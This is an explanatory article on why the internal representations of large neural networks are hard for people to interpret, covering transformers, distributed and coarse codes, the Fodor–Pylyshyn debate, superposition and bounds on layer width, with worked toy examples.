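# Why the internal representations of large learned systems are hard for people to read

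## What an internal representation is

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large collection of numbers set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude take in text, do long chains of multiplication and addition on it, and predict what comes next. An internal representation, or internal code, is the pattern of numbers in which such a network holds information between its input and its output.

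The owner of a network can print every number in it exactly, at any stage of the computation, and repeat the run at will. Neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau says that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals within minutes. He calls this "an embarrassment of data". But the owner still does not know what the numbers mean, and neither do the engineers who built the system. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

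### A sentence on its way through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. Suppose a user types "The river bank was". The model first splits the text into four tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of numbers. The list for "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or money. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, and in large ones it can have tens of thousands.

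The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several units called heads, which work side by side. For the token "bank", a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for "bank" and each token before it a list called a key. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share that its token receives in a mixture, and the head adds this mixture to the vector at "bank". Information from "river" can reach "bank" in this way. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately and adds a further vector computed from it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the whole step as one short sum:

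vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets all the layers pass information to one another.

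After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token, "was", by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for GPT-2-type models. If training has gone well, "muddy" and "steep" have higher probabilities than "overdrawn". The layers make this possible. Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, which can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn only which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so after "was" it would have no information about the river.

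The largest open models of 2026 depart somewhat from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a family of models that replace the ordinary connection between layers with a scheme called mHC. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, layers can also draw on the streams of earlier layers through an attention score. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) excludes this channel from its theory. Barez and colleagues still use the plain sum to introduce the subject.

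### A toy vector

Suppose a network represents each word as a vector of three numbers. The vector for "bank" starts as (2, 1, 0), an attention head adds (−1, 1, 1) using information from "river", and the MLP then adds (−1, 1, 0). The numbers in these vectors are called activations. The network computes them for each input, so a text about savings would produce different ones. Weights are the numbers that training has fixed, and they set how strongly one part of the network affects another.

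A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation under way, that the network represents. Suppose this network represents the feature "land beside water" as the second activation plus the third, minus the first. A fixed weighted combination of activations like this is called a direction, because geometrically it measures how far the activation vector extends a certain way. Another direction, the first activation plus the second, represents the feature "this token is a noun".

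| Stage, at the token "bank" | Vector | "Land beside water" | "Noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 0) | −1 | 3 |
| After attention | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| After the MLP | (0, 3, 1) | 4 | 3 |

The MLP's contribution came from a neuron, a unit of a layer that has one activation for each token position. To get its activation, this neuron computes the "land beside water" reading, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. The reading is 2 after the attention step, so the activation is 1, and the neuron adds 1 times its output weights (−1, 1, 0) to the stream. If the attention head had brought nothing from "river", the reading would have stayed at −1 and the neuron would have added nothing.

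Only someone who has the two recipes can tell what an entry in the table such as (0, 3, 1) represents. The owner of a real network has the vectors and all the weights, but no list of recipes. Many features are thought to be directions of this sort, though Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation and cite features that do not fit it.

A feature is decodable if an observer can extract it from the activations, but the network uses it only if changing it changes what the network does. Even a correct recipe for extracting a feature therefore doesn't establish that the network uses it. For example, "noun" would be decodable but unused if no later weights acted on its direction.

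### Why training leaves no labels

The recipes are missing because the training procedure does not require them. In each round, the model predicts the next token at many places in many texts, and the procedure computes an error, which is large wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which took at least about 350,000 rounds.

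Its error also included a term that rewarded predicting a token further ahead, and another, with a weight of 0.0001, that discouraged the model from spreading its work too unevenly over its components. These terms concern accuracy and the efficient use of hardware, and none of them depends on whether a person can understand the resulting numbers. Training by reward doesn't take this into account either. As Bau describes it, the procedure strengthens connections when the answer is right and weakens them when it is wrong.

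Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In the toy case, a quarter turn changes (0, 3, 1) into (3, 0, 1). The recipe for "land beside water" becomes the sum of all three numbers and still gives 4, and the recipe for "noun" becomes the first number minus the second and still gives 3. The two networks make identical predictions and so have identical errors, which means that reducing the error cannot favour whichever arrangement is easier for people to read.

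Neurons inside the MLP are different because the step that replaces negative numbers with zero acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Each neuron is therefore a distinct unit of computation, which is one reason researchers began by trying to read neurons one at a time.

Designers can write labels into the procedure. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has to express its input in terms of concepts that people chose beforehand. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy usually suffers when the list leaves out something relevant, and that a later variant recovered the accuracy by also letting unlabelled information through. Representations without labels can still be orderly. In the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected individual neurons in an earlier kind of language network found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, although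 nobody had specified that they should.

### Four meanings of "hard to read"

People who call a network unreadable can mean several things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest reason internal representations are hard to read is that a large model has too many neurons for a person to go through. The count depends on the definition. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that "neuron" can refer to a single dimension of any activation, but researchers usually mean the units inside the MLPs. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 of these. At one minute per neuron, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about two and a half years to look at them all.

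Current models are far larger. Many are mixtures of experts, in which a layer holds hundreds of small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 61 layers with 385 experts each and 3,072 neurons per expert, or about 72 million neurons. Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight release (one whose weights anyone can download) when *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reviewed it in summer 2026. Based on the dimensions listed in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, it has about 254 million neurons, some 826 times as many as GPT-2 XL, and surveying them at one minute each would take over 2,000 working years. A single token passes through only about 5 million of them, roughly 2 per cent, but different tokens can take different routes, so a survey would still have to cover them all.

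Machines can also take over the work of explaining so many neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and score how well each explanation accounted for the neuron's behaviour. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of a perfect 1. GPT-4's limitations may be part of the reason, since it did worse than human explainers and stronger models did better than weaker ones. Still, the neurons remained largely unexplained even with most of the human labour removed, which suggests that their number was not the only obstacle.

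Another possibility is that the network has no separable parts of the kind a reader looks for. In the toy vector, "land beside water" involves all three numbers, and the first two also take part in "noun", so the first number has no meaning by itself. Individual neurons in real models often respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a typical 50-layer transformer, the neurons before the midpoint outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by 100 to 1, and everything they pass to the equally many neurons after the midpoint has to go through that stream. They expect such bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret.

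A part might also be distinct and still have no human name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they explicitly allow for concepts that have no natural description in human terms. OpenAI raised the same possibility about the neurons that GPT-4 failed to explain. Some might respond to a single concept for which people have no word, and others to many distinct concepts. Every short description fails in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from a low score alone which one applies.

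The last meaning is that an explanation can seem to succeed and still be incomplete. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The description "responds to full stops" may be accurate, but it does not show whether the neuron is preparing a capital letter for the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. It may also fail on kinds of text that nobody tried. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. Explanations of larger components have the same weakness. A researcher may show that a certain MLP retrieves facts about Paris but miss other parts of the network that contribute to the same answer. Barez and colleagues regard this as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier, but they also say that it is hard to tell whether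 an identified computation is sufficient or is one of several working together.

Most people who use these systems never try to read the internal code. They need to state a problem without knowing the code, and language interfaces let them do this by accepting requests in ordinary written or spoken words.

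## Codes spread over many neurons

A network would be easiest to read if it had one neuron for each thing it represents. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call this a local representation. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many entities. Without the second property, the code for "chimpanzee" could be spread over a hundred units that responded only to chimpanzees, and a reader could still label each one.

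In a sparse code, only a small fraction of the units are active for any one item. A local code is the extreme case, with a single active unit. Distributed codes can be sparse or dense.

A local code with n units can represent n things. If each unit is either on or off and every combination can stand for something, n units can form 2^n patterns. A hundred units then give about 1.3 × 10^30 patterns instead of 100. Even a sparse code with exactly three of the hundred units active gives 161,700 patterns.

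Single neurons become less informative as codes become more economical. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note with the same main title as the 1986 chapter, illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscience literature. With four colours and four shapes, three possible codes compare as follows:

| Code | Neurons needed | What one neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
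| Local | 16 | One combination, such as "red circle" |
| One neuron per property | 8 | One colour or one shape |
| Dense | 4 | Eight of the 16 objects, which may have nothing in common |

The dense code works only when one object is present, because the single objects already take up all 16 of its patterns. The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square together by activating the neuron for each. The eight-neuron code would activate "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", but a red square and a blue circle would produce the same pattern. Hinton and colleagues use the term "binding problem" for this failure to specify which color belongs to which shape.

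Even a local code can mislead a reader. Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a named property from activations. Olah points out that a probe could predict "red" from the 16 neurons of the local code by adding up the activations of the four neurons for red objects, although the code has no separate feature for red.

Distributed codes also let a network generalise without a separate mechanism for doing so. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for "chimpanzee". Many of the same units are active for "gorilla", so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. With one unit per animal, the change would affect only chimpanzees. Sharing units therefore helps the network with its task, though it also makes each unit hard to label.

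### Coarse coding

Units that each respond to a broad range of positions can locate something more precisely than units that respond to a narrow range. Hinton and colleagues show this for a dot in a plane, where each unit turns on whenever the dot is inside its zone. They measure accuracy by counting how many different patterns the units produce as the dot moves along a straight line.

Suppose a dot crosses a square with sides of length 1, and 100 units respond to its position. If the units divide the square into a 10-by-10 grid, the dot passes through 10 cells and produces 10 patterns. If each unit instead has a circular zone of radius 0.1 with a randomly placed centre, the dot enters every zone whose centre is within 0.1 of its path, which is about 20 zones, ignoring the edges of the square. The pattern changes when the dot enters a zone and again when it leaves, so one crossing produces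 about 40 patterns. With a radius of 0.2, it produces about 80.

For a feature with k dimensions, the accuracy of this coarse coding is proportional to n × r^(k−1), where n is the number of units and r is the radius of their zones. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to specify, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2^5, or 32. The accuracy of a grid grows only with the kth root of n.

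A reader who looks at one active unit with radius 0.2 learns only that the dot is in a zone covering an eighth of the square. To find the dot's precise position, the reader has to combine information from about a dozen active units.

The method fails when several points are close together. If two dots are 0.1 apart in the square with the larger zones, a third dot halfway between them will usually turn on no further unit, because nearly every zone that contains it also contains one of the others. The two dots alone then produce the same pattern as all three. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues recommend zones about as wide as the spacing between the features present at the same time. Neighbouring points also share most of their units and so tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network, which suits a task only if neighbouring points call for similar responses.

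Words with similar spellings, such as "cat" and "cot", can have unrelated meanings. Even so, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to link 20 three-letter strings to randomly chosen meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which took part in many words. It produced the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. With one intermediate unit removed, the network typically made slightly more errors on several words rather than losing any one word completely. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, it made 140 errors, and in 83 of these it produced the exact meaning of another word. Removing a unit therefore would not clearly link it to any one word.

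### A network that learned two family trees

In early work on distributed codes, researchers often chose the patterns themselves, but Hinton (1986) trained a network to learn its own in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. Barez and colleagues place this work early in the history of interpretability.

The network had to learn two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. Given a person and one of 12 relationships, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to activate the output units for the right people, here both of Colin's aunts. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input didn't show which people were alike. The 24 person units fed into a layer of only six, so the network had to represent each person as a pattern of activity across those six. The relationships had a separate group of six units, and two further layers combined the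 information.

The trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them, going through the set 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting weights. The network got all four right in one run and three in the other.

Hinton then looked at the weights leading into the six person units and found that the units encoded properties nobody had given the network. Unit 1 mainly distinguished English people from Italians. Most of the other units did not encode that distinction, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar activation patterns. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and Unit 6 encoded the branch of the family.

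None of the six person units encoded sex, which Hinton initially found surprising. His explanation is that words such as "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer, which makes the first person's sex redundant. One of the six relationship units was devoted to predicting the sex of the answer. A reader who looked only for properties that people find obvious would have searched for sex among the person units and missed the distinction between branches.

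This code was distributed, yet Hinton could label several of its units. He had advantages that the reader of a language model lacks. He knew everything there was to know about the 24 people, and he had made the weights easier to interpret by shrinking each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that only useful weights stayed large. To avoid arguing over whether a unit really "means" that someone is old, he suggested listing the people for whom it is active. That list is short for 24 people, but nobody could write one out for all the texts a language model might receive.

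### Spread out without being compressed

Some of the features in Hinton's network lined up with single units. They could have been spread over several units without any loss of information. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and stores two features with strengths f1 and f2 as

A = (f1 + f2)/√2 and B = (f1 − f2)/√2

If f1 is 3 and f2 is 1, A is about 2.83 and B is about 1.41. Both neurons respond to both features, so each would look polysemantic, the usual term for a neuron that responds to apparently unrelated things. But (A + B)/√2 is exactly 3, the value of f1, and (A − B)/√2 is exactly 1, the value of f2. Reading the features along these two directions means rotating the axes by 45 degrees and flipping one of them.

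In this rotated code, the layer has as many dimensions as features, and each of the two features can be read without error from the other, so it is not superposition. Olah calls it a trivial kind of distributed code because rotation leaves the geometry unchanged. In practice, the layer is still hard to read for someone who does not know the angle of rotation.

### What gives a layer preferred axes

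Swapping the two strengths, so that f1 is 1 and f2 is 3, leaves A at 2.83 but changes B to −1.41. If the layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, B becomes 0, and later layers can recover only the sum of the two features. If each feature had its own neuron, the values 1 and 3 would pass through unchanged.

An operation that acts on each neuron separately therefore gives a layer preferred axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) makes the general point that such elementwise functions depend on the directions of the coordinate system. Multiplication by a matrix of trained weights does not, so the toy vector could be rotated without changing any prediction.

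*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests whether representations follow these axes by using an artificial activation function whose preferred axes the experimenter can rotate. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) reports that representations in that work tended to align with the preferred axes and to move with them. This is evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, but it does not guarantee one feature per neuron.

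Trained transformers often have preferred axes in the residual stream, although by this reasoning they should have none. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 numbers per token. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extreme values. A feature in a random direction would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, so extreme values on a few of them point to preferred axes. When the researchers randomly rotated the activations, the values followed an ordinary bell curve.

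To find the cause, they replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. Rotating this modified model barely changed its error, and models trained with rotations built in performed as well as the original, which was evidence against rounding errors as the cause. The main remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that scales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients.

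Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises with extreme values, exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error. The comparison is direct but covers only one small model.

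*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simpler problem, fitting a matrix. Rotating the axes changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size but left gradient descent's solution unchanged to within rounding error. The rotation did not make Adam's solutions systematically better or worse. A training procedure can therefore depend on the choice of axes even when the error it reduces does not. These results do not show what the outlier coordinates represent.

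### The objection from the structure of thought

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of this kind could not explain human thought. Their target in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* was connectionism, the view that the mind works as a network of simple units. The core of their argument has four steps:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
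2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts. The same symbol for John occurs in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to its position.
3. Connectionist representations have no such structure. Active units for "John", "loves" and "Mary" form a mere set, and the connections between units determine only which unit activates which.
4. A network could therefore just as easily have one of the two thoughts without the other, and connectionism does not explain why people have both.

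Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could at best be the machinery on which a system of symbols runs.

The third step is the binding problem again. Hinton and colleagues had already proposed solving it by first combining each part with its role into a new pattern, such as "John as the one who loves", and then adding these patterns together. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky rejected the third step in his reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He objected that they had mostly considered networks with one unit per concept, and he worked out the tensor product, an exact way to build structure into distributed codes.

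In this example, the pattern (5, 10) represents John and (20, 15) represents Mary. The role of lover is (0.6, 0.8), and the role of loved one is (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying each number of the person by each number of the role binds the person to the role. John as lover becomes (3, 4, 6, 8), and Mary as loved one becomes (16, −12, 12, −9). "John loves Mary" is their sum, (19, −8, 18, −1), while "Mary loves John" is (16, 13, 17, 6).

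We can find the lover in the first thought by combining each half of the pattern with the lover role: 19 × 0.6 − 8 × 0.8 = 5, and 18 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 10. The result, (5, 10), stands for John. The recovery is exact because the two role patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The same procedure works for any pair of people, so a network that used it could represent both thoughts.

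Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this was not enough. A symbol in a written sentence can have effects because it is physically present whenever the sentence is. John's pattern (5, 10) appears nowhere in (19, −8, 18, −1), and they argued that an absent part cannot cause anything. For an artificial network, experiments can partly settle this question. If later weights carry out the recovery step, replacing John's contribution with someone else's will change what the network does, even though no group of neurons contains John's pattern on its own.

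The two positions suggest looking for different things. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, a network that handles such sentences systematically must implement symbols at some level, and a reader should look for a pattern that recurs whenever a sentence involves John. Single neurons may be the wrong place to look, just as single transistors are in a computer. Their argument gives no reason to expect symbols in a network that is not systematic.

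On Smolensky's account, a search for one fixed pattern could fail even in a systematic network. John contributes the pattern (3, 4, 6, 8) as lover and (4, −3, 8, −6) as loved one. These patterns are at right angles, so a search for either one would miss John in the other role. The reader would have to find the role patterns before finding John.

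## More features than dimensions

Exact recovery in Smolensky's scheme depends on the directions being at right angles to each other, and a layer with m dimensions can have at most m such directions. A network with more than m features to represent must drop some or let their directions overlap.

Researchers usually describe this with the equation h = Wf. The list f holds the values of d features, for instance 1 for "this text is French" and 0 for "this text mentions a dog". W is a table of numbers in which each column is one feature's direction. The activation vector h is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's value. It has m numbers, where m is smaller than d.

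The simplest way to read a feature is to multiply h by the feature's column, number by number, and add up the results. If every column has length 1, the total is the feature's own value plus interference from the other active features. Each of those features adds its own value times the cosine of the angle between its column and the column being read.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, count a set of features as in superposition when each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's in the set and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. A decoder is any procedure that estimates the feature values from h. Its score for a feature is the share of that feature's variance it explains, so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

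The overlap condition rules out the previous section's rotated code, because its directions stay at right angles. The recovery condition rules out layers that have mixed their features so thoroughly that no one can recover them. A small set of features can meet both conditions, so showing that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions also requires counting them.

### Two features in one number

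Suppose a layer has one dimension and has to store two features, f1 and f2. Each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the other. The layer stores them as h = f1 − f2, so their directions are opposite.

Researchers call the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero a ReLU. A ReLU decoder reads f1 as ReLU(h) and f2 as ReLU(−h). The best linear decoder reads f1 as p + h/2 and f2 as p − h/2. With p = 0.01, the two compare as follows:

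| Active features | Share of inputs | h | ReLU reading of f1, f2 | Linear reading of f1, f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| Only f1 | 0.99% | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.51, −0.49 |
| Only f2 | 0.99% | −1 | 0, 1 | −0.49, 0.51 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

The ReLU decoder fails only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This fraction is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01, and it approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer. The linear decoder is off by about a half whenever exactly one feature is active, and explains half the variance however rare the features are.

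The layer could instead use its one dimension for f1 alone and always output 0 for f2. The expected squared error would then be p, compared with 2p² for the shared code. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that the layer represents. In this example, it would score poorly on f1, even though the next ReLU in the network could recover f1 almost perfectly.

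Recovering features can fail on some inputs even when their directions are as far apart as possible. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane, with 120 degrees between their directions. The cosine between any two is −1/2, so when only one feature is active, its interference with the other two is negative and a ReLU removes it, making recovery exact. But if all three are active with equal strength, the three directions add up to zero. The layer's activations are then the same as when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

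### A thousand dimensions

High-dimensional spaces have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than low-dimensional ones. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in either the positive or negative direction. Suppose 40 other features are active, each with value 1. Their contributions partly cancel, so the total interference is typically about √40 × 0.03, or 0.2. The measured value is then about 1 ± 0.2 for an active feature and 0 ± 0.2 for an inactive one.

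The more features a layer stores, the more false alarms a reader will get. If the reader counts every reading above 0.5 as active, an inactive feature passes by accident about 0.6 per cent of the time. With 100,000 stored features, this produces about 600 false alarms alongside the 40 or so features that are active. If only ten features are active at a time, the typical interference falls to 0.1, and most inputs produce no false alarms.

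Placing the directions carefully barely reduces their average overlap. The Welch bound implies that with 100,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared cosine between pairs is at least about 99 per cent of its value for random directions. A network can still benefit from which features overlap, for instance if the overlapping features rarely occur together.

### What small networks learn

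Such codes exist, but training may not find them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested this by training small networks to pass artificial features through a narrow layer and then restore them. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network computed h = Wf, read each feature along its own column of W, added a constant called a bias, and applied a ReLU. The training error was the squared difference between the original and restored values, weighted by each feature's importance.

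In one experiment, 20 features had to pass through five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the network used its five dimensions for the five most important features and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A network without the final ReLU represented only the top five at every level of sparsity.

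With five features and two dimensions, the stages are easy to picture:

- For dense features, the two most important each had a dimension to themselves, and the network dropped the other three.
- At 80 per cent sparsity, the network stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions.
- At 90 per cent sparsity, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Sparsity matters because of the ReLU. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference, and a small negative bias can also remove weak positive interference. Sharing dimensions therefore mainly causes errors when several features are active together, which becomes rare as sparsity rises, whereas dropping a feature causes an error every time it is active. In a linear network, even a single active feature disturbs the readings of the others, and the resulting error always outweighs the benefit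 of storing an extra feature.

A network with one dimension for two features either ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension. The outcome depended on how sparse the features were and how important the second was relative to the first, and it changed abruptly as these varied. Calculating the error of each encoding by hand gave the same result, because the best encoding changes wherever two error curves cross.

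In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated the fraction of a dimension each feature received. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a fraction of 1. The fractions clustered at a few values: 3/4 (four features as a tetrahedron in three dimensions), 2/3 (three as a triangle in two), 1/2 (two as an opposite pair in one), 2/5 (five as a pentagon in two) and 3/8 (eight as a square antiprism, a twisted cube, in three). The groups often lay at right angles to each other, so features from different groups didn't interfere.

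Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was "too elegant to be true" and specific to their set-up. Shi and colleagues report that a related toy model with a different training objective tends to put features in one large overlapping block instead.

The arrangement also depended on which features occurred together. The networks placed features that always appeared together at right angles if there was room, and otherwise close to each other. With even less room, they merged the two into a single direction that represented their combination. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposing directions. Two unrelated features that share a direction may therefore be a pair that seldom occurs in the same text.

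### How wide a layer has to be

The estimate of 0.2 for 40 active features assumed that positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the interference reaches 40 × 0.03, or about 1.2, which is larger than the feature itself. To guarantee an error below 0.2 even then, every cosine would have to be below 0.005. A layer that stores many more features than it has dimensions would need tens of thousands of dimensions to achieve this. By this reasoning, the required width grows with the square of the number of active features.

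Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that no cleverer linear design can do much better. They separate two claims that people often run together: that a layer stores features linearly, as in h = Wf, and that a linear decoder can read them back. The second claim is stronger and requires more width. With k for the largest number of features active at once, the bounds that Shi and colleagues collect are:

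| Decoder | Width | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed linear map | k² log d is enough; (k²/log k) × log(d/k) is necessary | Values between −1 and 1; no feature's error may exceed a fixed tolerance on any allowed input. The necessary width holds for tolerances below 1/2, k from 2 up to the order of log d, and large d |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(d/k) is enough | Recovery is exact, but any small group of columns of W must behave almost as if at right angles; suitable random columns do |

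These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the required width grows rather than how many dimensions a particular model needs. Doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width for a linear decoder but only about doubles it for sparse optimisation. In both cases, the required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of stored features, so the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) proves that the order k log(d/k) cannot be improved for general inputs, including those that are not exactly sparse.

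Sparse optimisation needs less width because it adapts to each input, searching for a small set of active features that together would produce the observed h. A network layer applies a linear map followed by a ReLU or a similar operation, and does not run such a search. Shi and colleagues list no general width bound for this kind of layer, since the result depends on the operation and the inputs. Some researchers have argued that a network could not use features that only a search can recover, but this was untested when they argued it. If several layers together can recover such features, the network could be using features that simple readings miss.

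All these results also assume that the decoder has W. Someone reading a trained network has to estimate W first, which the sparse autoencoders described later are meant to do.

### Storing a feature and computing a new one

A network has to keep features for later layers and compute new ones, such as "river bank" from "river" and "bank". Computing features can require much more width than keeping them.

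Adler and Shavit (2024) prove this with a counting argument in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Suppose a network must compute, for each of a million chosen pairs of input features, whether both are active, and that its weights must be able to produce these million outputs in any order. Specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits, which the weights must contain. If the network has one m × m layer of eight-bit weights, m must be at least about 1,500.

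Adler and Shavit show that, in general, a network computing D outputs in a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows at least as fast as √(D log D). Storing D on-or-off features takes a width of order log D, provided that the number active at once stays below a fixed limit. Going from a million features to a trillion therefore doubles the width needed for storage but multiplies the minimum width for computing by about 1,400. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this minimum when at most two inputs are active.

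*Compressed Computation* (2025) infers that models are likely to face strong pressure to fit their computation into as few neurons as possible. The bound, however, applies only to a design that must be able to produce every possible list, and a single task with a regular structure can need less. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that makes the ANDs of all pairs of d features readable at a width of about √d, apart from logarithmic factors. Such factors can be enormous: a variant with one neuron per input feature needs a width that grows only as the eighth power of log d, but that is already about 25 billion for a million features.

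At least some small networks can learn to use the same neurons for several computations. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious circuit uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network shared neurons between features and approximated the absolute values of more than 40 of them.

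A later series of experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, shows that such results can easily mislead. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network beat a baseline that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up added a small linear mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed it. In a third study, a network trained on the clean task with squared error computed half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared neurons among features only when the researchers penalised large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

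### From toy networks to language models

The usual argument that language models use superposition has three premises: the models need many features, their width is limited, and the features are sparse. Each premise is plausible but needs a qualification.

Rare facts show most clearly why a model needs many features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people who are only modestly well known, whose names probably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that models represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Nobody has a full count of the features in any large model, because the number depends on what qualifies as a feature. Elhage and colleagues' working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote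 a neuron, which they admitted is slightly circular.

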